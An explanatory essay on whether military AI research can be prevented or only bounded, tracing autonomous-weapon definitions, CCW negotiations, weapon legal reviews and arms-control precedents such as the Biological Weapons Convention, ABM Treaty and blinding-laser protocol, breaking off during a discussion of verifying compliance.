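# Can military AI research be prevented, or only bounded? The debate and the proposed lines

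## What is military AI research, and at what stage can a rule stop it?

Military AI research is scientific and engineering work on artificial intelligence (AI) that is meant for armed forces, or that they could readily use, done before anyone builds a specific system for the field. Governments pay for some of it directly. Much of the rest happens in universities and companies whose staff have civilian products in mind. In Ukraine and Gaza, armed forces have already used results of this research, including weapons that carry out parts of an attack on their own and software that recommends targets.

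Some diplomats, lawyers, soldiers, engineers and campaigners ask whether anyone can stop military AI research at all. Others expect or want it to continue, and ask where to put a line of demarcation, a stated boundary between permitted and forbidden military AI. They most often look for it at the point where a machine decides to kill. Much depends on timing in both cases, because a rule against firing a weapon and a rule against studying the software inside it bind different people, often years apart.

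### What armed forces use AI for

Most of these uses are not weapons. Armed forces use AI to plan supplies and repairs, sort satellite images and intercepted messages, steer vehicles and aircraft, pick out possible targets in video, and present options to commanders. Military robots also do work that involves no shooting. *Frequently asked questions*, by Stop Killer Robots, lists bomb disposal, mine clearance, transport of equipment, search and rescue, and surveillance. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 250 organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

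The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, names three military uses of AI that most concern it: autonomous weapons, software that supports military decisions, and cyber operations. A ban on "military AI" would therefore cover much more than autonomous weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how this works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes.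 The person who activated it has chosen the profile but does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

This definition doesn't require AI. It covers landmines, the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The ICRC says that armed forces now typically use such weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that almost all of them are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. It also says that armed forces are loosening those constraints.

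A remotely piloted drone may fly and navigate by itself, but an older ICRC explanation notes that human operators select its targets and fire its weapons. It differs from an autonomous weapon in who performs those tasks, not in the aircraft, so an armed force can convert one into the other. The ICRC reports military interest in converting remotely controlled armed drones into autonomous weapons.

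Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Stop Killer Robots puts Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and the United States' Project Maven in this category because they process large amounts of data and propose targets, but a person decides whether to attack. The coalition accepts that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them, though it warns that people under time pressure may trust the recommendations too much.

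The main forum for arguing about these definitions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States attach separate protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the convention has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In November 2026, the parties extended the group's work for another two years, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

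The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can carry out every step from identifying a target to engaging it without an operator intervening. States continued to argue over the wording until September 2026. Because this wording requires a "combination", a trained model on a laboratory computer that nobody has joined to a weapon cannot be an autonomous weapon, however well it recognises tanks.

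### From a laboratory to a drone's seeker

Suppose a university group wants to make roads safer and develops a better method of recognising objects in photographs. It trains a model on public images of cars, lorries and animals, then publishes the method. This basic research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. To stop the military use at this stage, a government would have to stop the road-safety project as well.

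A defence laboratory then retrains the model to find armoured vehicles from the air, in smoke and poor light. This is applied research with a clear military purpose, but the laboratory may still have no weapon in mind. The ICRC notes that automatic target recognition software could be the basis for an autonomous weapon or could equally be used for decision support. For example, an analyst could use the retrained model to search hours of drone footage.

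Development begins when a contractor turns the research into a specific system. The contractor puts the model, a camera and a small processor into the nose of an explosive drone. Together they form the seeker, which finds a target and guides the drone to it. In one version, the operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the seeker tracks it. The ICRC does not count this "locking on" to a pre-defined target as the relevant kind of autonomy. In another version, the seeker searches an area and chooses a vehicle itself, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Both versions could use the same camera, processor and recognition model.

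Testing in simulation and on a range comes next, followed by production. The manufacturer may transfer the drone to another country. An army deploys it to units with instructions about where and against what they may launch it, and then a commander uses it.

States have mostly aimed their rules at the later part of this sequence. Treaty titles suggest this, though they are only a rough guide to what the treaties forbid. The title of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lists development, production and stockpiling, and that of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds use. The title of the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines lists use, stockpiling, production and transfer. The titles of the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons refer only to use. None of these titles includes the word "research".

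The December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) followed the same pattern. One paragraph would have had states refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, while letting them keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. It did not list research. A separate clause said that the draft's prohibitions must be taken into account in design and development, which would influence engineers' choices without forbidding their research.

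Even a rule on manufacturing was contentious. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair's decision to remove a paragraph that, by Austria's account, covered manufacturing. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Governments could not agree on a sentence about building weapons that would be unlawful to use, so they would presumably not have agreed on one about research either.

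Reluctance to give anything up is one reason for this preference for later stages, but there is also a practical one. The earlier a rule applies, the more civilian work it has to forbid and the harder it is to define what it forbids. A rule on use can describe a drone, a target and a place, while a rule on basic research can describe only a method and has to rely on a guess about what others will do with it. The weakness of a later rule is that it applies only after the seeker has been built.

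### The law that already applies

Autonomous weapons are not outside the law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs the use of every weapon, new or old, and three of its duties dominate this debate:

- Distinction: those who attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
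- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they can expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, e.g., by checking what the target is.

IHL also bans outright any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

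The three duties assume that someone judges each attack, as a drone pilot does when deciding whether to strike a vehicle. A commander who launches the self-selecting drone in the example does not judge each strike as it happens, so the ICRC concludes that the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This may be manageable over empty desert for ten minutes, but it is much harder over farmland for five hours, because a tractor might match the profile, or the crew of a real armoured vehicle might climb out and surrender just before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of operation, since each limit reduces the number of outcomes a commander has to consider.

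One existing rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions), requires a state to determine at each stage of the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) takes "study" to include the conception of a weapon, at the start of the research phase. A state that makes its own weapons should review them at that point, again when it builds and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's. A later modification that alters how the weapon functions requires a new review, and an update that enabled the seeker to recognise a new class of target would seem to be such a modification.

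In the ICRC's view, if the reviewers find that the law binding their state prohibits the weapon, the state should, as a matter of law, stop developing or acquiring it. The reviewers may also approve a weapon on conditions, for instance that troops never use it in towns.

But Article 36 does not restrict military AI research in general. The duty concerns a "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it would not cover the university's work on photographs, and it is doubtful whether it covers the defence laboratory's general-purpose recognition model. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. Each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish its findings. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states with a review procedure. Some states have not joined the protocol. Türkiye, for example, reminded the GGE that it has not, according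 to a machine-made United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, although the ICRC argues that all states have a duty to review new weapons regardless. Most importantly, the review tests whether a weapon would be lawful to use, so a self-selecting seeker that works reliably against warships in open sea could well pass.

### Preventing and bounding

Prevention means stopping the research itself. Its supporters can point out that knowledge is hard to take back once people have it, and that every stage after research is comparatively quick. A state that has studied, trained and tested a seeker, and has promised only not to deploy it, could break that promise in the first week of a war. Arms controllers call this quick move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability "breakout". On this view, a rule that applies only to finished weapons comes too late, because rivals will already have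 prepared for each other's breakout.

Bounding means permitting research but forbidding certain products or uses. Supporters argue that the same recognition software may clear mines, find survivors or help an analyst notice that a supposed barracks is a school, and that defending against hostile drones also takes research. Legal control may depend on research too. The ICRC's guide recommends that weapon reviewers have the power to order tests and experiments, since without them reviewers could not tell how often a weapon's seeker mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. However, bounding leaves much of the capability in place and relies on states to keep to the boundary.

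Public argument often blurs prevention and bounding, since the word "ban" could mean either. Many of the best-known campaigners favor bounding. Stop Killer Robots asks for prohibitions combined with regulation "rather than a full 'ban'". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the others. Its published demands do not include an end to military AI research. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) likewise recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach, and in resolution 80/57 the UN General Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty on that model.

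Some governments resist even this. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, Austria asks for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", while Russia sees no convincing case for restrictions beyond existing law. Türkiye joined the GGE's consensus that month on the understanding that nothing in the group's report affected states' ability to pursue legitimate research and development.

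The two positions overlap. Stop Killer Robots expects a weapons treaty to shape the development of technology, and it probably would to some extent. A ministry barred from fielding a seeker that targets people has less reason to fund one. It could still fund research on recognising people in aerial images and describe the work as search and rescue.

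## Has a treaty ever stopped military research?

None of the four best-known precedents stopped military research. The Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the nuclear test bans and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers all restrict only stages after research, and scientists continued related work under each. A few treaties do mention research. Those that made Africa and Central Asia nuclear-weapon-free zones forbid research on nuclear explosives, but most of their members never had a nuclear weapons programme or had already given one up. It is harder to get a state to stop studying a weapon it wants. Soviet negotiators tried to get the United States to do so in 1985, but dropped the idea within about a year.

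### Biological weapons: a line drawn by purpose

Until the 1970s the main rule on biological weapons was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited only their use. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Its ban begins with a weapon's development. In Article I, each party undertakes never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the agents the article describes, according to the text reproduced by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

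The list does not include research. The article forbids biological agents and toxins only of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with the weapons and equipment for delivering them. The drafters had little choice, because a laboratory that makes an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax and may need to know how well the vaccine works against the airborne form an attacker would use. No list of organisms or techniques could separate that work from an attacker's, so the convention distinguishes them by purpose.

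The purpose of research is very hard to see from outside, and the convention has no inspectors. Its parties promised to consult each other about problems, and they can complain to the UN Security Council. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes did real pharmaceutical work and also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Western governments were suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only when one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

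Adding the word "research" to Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would not have prevented the Soviet Biopreparat program. Biopreparat went well beyond research into development and production, which the convention already prohibited, and the Soviet government broke the rule because it expected not to be caught. The exception for protective work did help the program, because it provided an innocent explanation for the same fermenters and staff. Other parties behaved differently. By January 1976, the head of every US federal department and agency had certified its compliance.

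### Missile defence: a line at the laboratory door

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. They feared that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (National Security Archive, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

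The State Department (1972) explained the terms in a letter to the president. Each country could keep two defended areas with 100 launchers in each, and could go on developing fixed, land-based defences at agreed test ranges. But Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

Much then depended on when "development" begins. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban started when a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. An important reason, he said, was that laboratories are difficult to monitor. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* similarly summarises the testimony from that period as saying that development begins when testing begins. The treaty relied on "national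 technical means", i.e. satellites and other equipment with which each country watched the other from outside. Satellites could photograph a test range but not research inside a laboratory. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide things from it.

This arrangement could detect large objects, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Reagan administration declared a violation in January 1984, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. But the arrangement did little to stop research. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former agency that advised the US Congress, found that American spending on missile defence peaked in fiscal 1972 and fell after the treaty. That peak included deployment costs, so the fall is a poor measure of research alone. Congress still provided just under $1 billion for research in fiscal 1984.

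President Reagan had by then announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to find out whether the United States could defend itself against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Before SDI, the Defense Department had expected to spend about $12 billion on missile defence between 1984 and 1989, when the ABM Treaty was in force throughout. With SDI, the projection rose to $26 billion.

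### The Soviet proposal to ban research

When talks on nuclear and space weapons opened in Geneva in March 1985, Soviet negotiators asked for a ban on "development (including scientific research), testing and deployment" of weapons in space and weapons that could hit objects there. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) traces this proposal. Because it is a US intelligence assessment, its account of Soviet motives is guesswork, but it sets out in detail what the negotiators proposed and when.

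Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded at the start that it would be hard to verify a ban on writing papers inside a laboratory. He suggested beginning with the testing areas next door. His negotiators then tried to divide research into two kinds. They would allow basic and exploratory research, even if it tested whether a technology might work in a weapon, but ban "purposeful" research, meaning work under military instructions and contracts to create a specific type of weapon.

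Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made the same distinction to *Time* magazine that August. He said he meant Pentagon projects that had reached the point of producing models and field experiments, not fundamental science. He argued that if satellites could read car number plates, they could monitor outdoor tests. His strategic reason for drawing the line so early was that if the process is stopped there, interest in the later stages "will evaporate".

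The negotiators had trouble with terms such as "mock-up" because the two countries built mock-ups at different stages. Soviet engineers built them after the government had approved a weapon for full-scale development, while American contractors often built them before anyone had chosen a design. The same ban on mock-ups would therefore have restricted American work at an earlier stage than Soviet work.

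The CIA concluded that Soviet officials also came to see the proposal as politically ineffective, since the ABM Treaty did not forbid research and few people in the West thought scientific work should be banned. In the spring of 1986 the Soviets dropped "scientific research" and asked instead for a ban on building mock-ups and test models of space-based defences, inside or outside laboratories. Each side would open the relevant laboratories to the other. The CIA thought the new version would restrict much the same activities as the old one, and that the Soviet negotiators presented it as a bigger concession than it was.

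American officials were meanwhile arguing about what the ABM Treaty allowed. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced that it permitted testing of space-based defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, finds the legal basis for this reading very shaky, because the treaty defines a missile defence by what it does and not by the technology of 1972. But she points out that both sides accepted laboratory research, which she calls unverifiable. Congress refused to fund tests that broke the stricter reading, and for a time this was the main reason the testing limits held.

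### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* gives a Soviet account of the last session. Reagan offered to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while both countries continued the "research, development, and testing" that it permitted. Under his proposal, both would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. The two men went on to discuss eliminating all nuclear weapons within the decade.

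Gorbachev noticed that the American text did not mention laboratories and asked whether this was deliberate. Reagan said it was. Gorbachev insisted that work on SDI stay inside the laboratory for the ten years, because otherwise one side could test in space while the other was giving up its missiles. According to the State Department's record, he also stressed that the ban would not apply to research and testing in laboratories. Reagan replied that researchers sometimes have to work outside the laboratory, and that his critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise on SDI. Near the end, Gorbachev said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Reagan did not agree, and the meeting broke up over what he called "one word".

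The word probably didn't matter so much. Jack Matlock, one of Reagan's advisers, later argued that the limit would have made little difference to research still at a very early stage. According to the Center for History and New Media, Reagan believed that Congress would not fund SDI under such a limit. Some of SDI's supporters had a similar fear about the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty, arguing in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) that it would turn SDI into an "endless, wasteful research program" and eventually end it. Gorbachev also expected interest in SDI to fade if research was limited, but he wanted that outcome.

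The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weak. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which argued for the looser reading, acknowledged that the administration had run a "vigorous research program" under the strict one. Two weeks after Reykjavik, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, according to Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive, but it was too late for a deal. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, according to NTI. Withdrawal required only six months' notice, and US researchers had worked on missile defence for all thirty years of the treaty.

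### Nuclear tests: a line at the explosion

The nuclear test bans forbid a conspicuous event, a nuclear explosion, and place no limits on research. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground explosions because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small test from an earthquake. They moved their tests underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place.

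The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. It has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. But the organisation that prepares for it runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Nuclear weapons research continued without explosive tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and now maintains its warheads with supercomputer simulations, laser experiments and small underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. These methods draw on data from more than a thousand earlier American tests. A country without such data would find it harder to trust a new design, so the ban on explosions limits what researchers can learn even though it allows the research.

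### Blinding lasers: a line at transfer and use

The CCW's Protocol IV, which states adopted in October 1995, is much narrower. The law professor Rebecca Crootof writes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that it forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not to research, develop or produce them. It also permits lasers that serve another purpose, such as aiming a gun, and blind someone by accident.

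Governments negotiating the ban on blinding laser weapons insisted that it leave room for other military lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), quotes their statements from the negotiations. Sweden, which wanted the ban, said it had no intention of denying anyone the development of laser technology, military or civilian. The United States, which had already invested in blinding lasers, would support the ban only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices.

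Armed forces had reasons to give up blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross told them that such a weapon would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at its meetings expected rich countries to keep their lead for at most 20 or 30 years, after which their own soldiers would face the same weapon. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

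The protocol has worked as a rule about use. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated it and that no state had used such a laser in armed conflict. But research into how lasers damage eyes continued. According to Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons*, US military researchers said in 2000 that to protect soldiers from being blinded, they had to study which laser settings would hurt the cornea most. Those findings could also help in designing a blinding weapon, just as live anthrax kept for vaccine research could be used as a weapon.

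Human Rights Watch considers the protocol a model for banning autonomous weapons. States banned a weapon before anyone had used it, without restricting other uses of lasers. Armed forces still guide bombs with them, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight. A ban on what the group calls "fully autonomous weapons" could likewise leave self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones unrestricted.

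But its proposal goes further than the protocol. It would prohibit research and development on technology that is useful only for such weapons or explicitly intended for them, and it would bar states from placing contracts to develop the weapons. The Soviet negotiators in Geneva had also tried to separate permitted from prohibited research by its purpose and contracts. Hardly any target-recognition software is useful only for autonomous weapons, so most cases would depend on what a ministry wrote in its contract, and a ministry could evade the rule by describing the software as "decision support".

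Crootof objects that lasers were an unusually easy case. She combined two historical studies of weapons bans into a list of twelve features that make success more likely, and found that only one, an active public campaign, counted in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons. With lasers, governments knew exactly what they were giving up and had substitutes. They could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, or even to kill. Crootof calls this distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre". A contributor to Just Security, a website on law and national security, adds that a ban on a named technology can become outdated, for example if doctors learn to treat the blindness that justified it.

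Autonomous weapons have no such substitutes where a person would react too slowly or could not survive. Armed forces already had some autonomous weapons in 2015, nobody could agree which ones a ban would cover, and an outsider would struggle to tell when someone had broken the ban. Crootof complains in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that no one had offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of armed conflict.

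Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons would change war far more than blinding lasers would have, and concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof's argument is stronger. Urgency is a reason to want a ban, but it does not make governments more willing to accept one, and they tend to keep weapons they expect to be decisive. Her case has also grown stronger because the memorandum assumed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and the use of partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine makes it harder to call a ban pre-emptive. Her case has become a little weaker on definitions, because the GGE has since produced draft wording, though states dispute it.

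She thinks states may still regulate what they won't prohibit, and would like a new framework convention on autonomous weapons with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) calls the laser ban a success but describes such early regulation of new weapons as the exception.

### What carries over to software

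| Agreement | Earliest stage it forbids | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, except for protective or other peaceful purposes | No inspectors; consultation and complaints | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Field testing of mobile, sea-, air- and space-based defences | Satellites and other national technical means | Research continued and later grew; the United States left in 2002 |
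| Nuclear test bans (1963 and 1996) | Test explosions | Seismic and other sensors | Tests moved underground, then became rare; research continued by simulation |
| CCW Protocol IV (1995) | Transfer and use of blinding lasers | None of its own | No known use in war; research on eye damage continued |

The missile-defence and test-ban treaties drew the line at a step the other side could observe. The Biological Weapons Convention drew it at a stage too early for anyone to check, and a major party cheated on a vast scale. The laser protocol also has no means of checking compliance, but few armed forces badly wanted the weapon. Judging by these treaties, a rule is most likely to hold when outsiders can see violations or when states have little desire to commit them.

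No major power has been subject to a ban on research into a weapon it wanted, so the historical record cannot prove that such a ban must fail. The Soviet proposal came closest to one, but it collapsed for political reasons before anyone could find out whether open laboratories would have been enough to verify compliance.

An observable step is harder to find in software development. A test of a space-based missile defence needs a launch, which satellites can detect. The two versions of the explosive drone in the earlier example would fly over the same test range in the same way, and satellite images would not show which one was choosing its own target. Engineers can also do much of the training and testing indoors. Nuclear weapon designers use simulation in place of tests they would otherwise want to carry out, whereas AI engineers use it routinely. AI engineers still need field trials to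 learn how well a seeker works in smoke, in bad light or under jamming, so a ban on trials would hinder them if anyone could enforce it.

Military AI can also move from the laboratory to the battlefield much faster than SDI could. At Reykjavik both leaders assumed that nobody could deploy a space-based defence for about ten years, and Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, had said it would take at least that long to learn whether one was worth building. A rule that kept SDI in the laboratory would have given the Soviet Union years of warning. An army that already owns drones with suitable cameras and processors might need only a software update to break out of a similar rule. The phrase "specifically designed" is less helpful for AI too, because an update can give a weapon a function it lacked when inspectors examined it.

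Biological weapons are probably the closest comparison, because the work is dual-use, the laboratories can be small and its legality depends on its purpose. But a state that cheats has to grow the agent in quantity and store it, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it with almost no effort. Drones and explosives cannot be copied that way. An army that wants ten thousand drones that select their own targets has to build or buy them. Foreign intelligence services may well be able to count the drones, but they could not learn from the count whether the operator or the seeker chooses the target.

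## Why do many analysts think military AI research cannot be prevented?

Since 2013 several American analysts have argued that armed forces will adopt AI whatever campaigners and diplomats do. Their best-known statements are about autonomous weapons, an arms race and military use in general, and none is about research alone. The conclusion about research is an inference from their argument. If armed forces keep adopting AI, they will keep wanting to study it, and outsiders are even less likely to see that research than the weapons. All of these analysts also think governments or researchers can influence what happens.

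### From "a ban won't work" to "likely impossible"

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons". The American law professors Anderson and Waxman replied in 2013 with *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They argued that no army would decide all at once whether to build such a weapon, because autonomy arrives "one small automated step at a time". They called the advance of automation "frankly inevitable", although they expected truly autonomous weapons to stay rare for some time.

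One example these analysts give is a small armed robot that scouts for infantry in a town. The first version looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The next version starts an attack unless the operator vetoes it. A later version fires without asking, except when it calculates that the harm to civilians may exceed a set level. An enemy can jam or hack the robot's radio link to its operator, which gives the army a reason to let the robot work without that link.

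Anderson and Waxman concluded that a treaty would have little influence on the states most likely to build these weapons, and that even willing states could not agree on which weapons it covered. They expected some parties to cheat, which the technology's civilian uses would make easier. They also opposed prevention whether or not it would work, because they thought machines might one day spare more civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. In their New Republic article *Armed Robots*, they called it "especially pernicious" to ban research and development before anyone knew what the benefits were.

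The war in Ukraine and the GGE's long dispute over definitions have mostly borne out Anderson and Waxman's forecast. But a weapon can be regulated even if it develops in small steps, just as legislators set speed limits although cars gain speed gradually. For the scouting robot, at least one obvious place for a rule is the version in which nobody has to approve an attack. Gradual change does make it harder for states to agree on that limit and for anyone to notice when an army has passed it, since the last step may be a change of settings. Anderson and Waxman called "sensible regulation" of these weapons "both possible and desirable". They wanted it to grow out of weapon reviews and exchanges between governments, and feared that a treaty written too early would soon be out of date.

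In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers tried to prevent a global arms race with an open letter, quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). It warned that such a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, replied that the race was already well under way, because AI research had long been connected to defence. He added that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which do not select or attack targets themselves. He wanted AI researchers to help manage the race by watching for new weapons technology and preparing for "Track II" diplomacy, or informal talks between people who do not represent their governments. These talks could lay the groundwork for later arms control agreements.

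"Preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible," Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They compared AI to aircraft. Fear of aerial bombing led to an 1899 treaty against using armed aircraft, but states soon abandoned their restraint and fought an air war in 1914–18. Allen and Chan thought outright bans on AI in national security were unrealistic and proposed "safe and effective technology management" as a more modest goal. Yet they also recommended that the US government study which uses of AI it should try to restrict by treaty. They evidently meant that armed forces would use more AI overall, and left open whether states could give up particular uses.

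Some later writers doubt that there was ever a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* flatly denies it, but warns that belief in a race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. A later Belfer Center account describes AI as far from a strategic military priority before 2017, when the United States set up Project Maven and China published a national AI plan. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a defence analyst estimates that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US Department of Defense's budget and says the real contest is over which organisation can successfully adopt the technology.

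These objections weaken Geist's description more than his conclusion. If armed forces fund only a small part of the research they use, a ban on what they fund would not affect most of the research they use.

### Civilian research that armies can borrow

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect and has a fundamentally military purpose. AI also helps people shop, farm and trade shares. Allen and Chan found that most advances came from companies and universities, and that private funding far exceeded US government spending. A ban on all research of military value would therefore cover far more than the road-safety project in the earlier example.

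The argument is hard to rebut for basic research but weaker for applied research. According to the 2018 article, commercial advances will spread quickly to armed forces if the algorithms they want are closely related to civilian ones. That condition holds for recognising a lorry in a clear photograph. But a model that has to find a camouflaged vehicle through smoke, from a drone whose signals the enemy is jamming, needs images and field trials that no road-safety project would provide. A government could refuse to fund such work without affecting civilian science, though its main worry would be that a rival was funding it.

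### Why nobody wants to stop first

Two rivals may each build drones that select their own targets, even if both would be better off if neither did, because the worst outcome is to be the only one without them. Anderson and Waxman applied this reasoning to the United States. They argued that other countries were developing the same technologies, so it was "a dangerous mistake" to think that American restraint could have kept them from appearing. They also expected careful states to be at a disadvantage, because a weapon that can obey the law of armed conflict in a crowded town is hard to build, while "autonomous and unlawful is easy." A careful state might then need faster and more autonomous defences against a rival's crude machines.

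A state can decide on its own to stop developing a weapon. Allen and Chan note that as biological weapons became cheaper and simpler, the United States moved from developing them aggressively to voluntary restraint, presumably because a rich country had little to gain from perfecting a weapon that poorer ones could then copy. The same reasoning might apply to cheap autonomous drones, since Allen and Chan expected commercial AI to give weak states and armed groups a form of long-range precision strike. But American restraint would do less to keep drones expensive, because companies would keep making the cameras, processors and recognition software cheaper for their civilian customers.

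A state that refuses to stop military AI research alone may be willing to stop if its rivals do too. It needs some assurance that they have stopped, so the disagreement shifts from whether states are willing to stop to whether they can check each other's compliance.

### What it takes to catch a cheat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), argues that arms control deals are rare partly because inspections can expose a state's military weaknesses. Two rivals who agreed to build fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money. People usually attribute the rarity of such deals to the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors in. Someone who checks a base for forbidden weapons, however, may also learn how best to attack it. A workable deal has to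 open a state enough to reveal cheating but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose that a state which cheats in secret gains 10, and that being caught costs it 30 in sanctions and a rival's build-up, both compared with keeping its promise. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the expected value of cheating is

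(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 30.

This equals zero when *p* = 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, so the state gains by cheating only when *p* is below 25%. Inspectors therefore don't have to find most violations.

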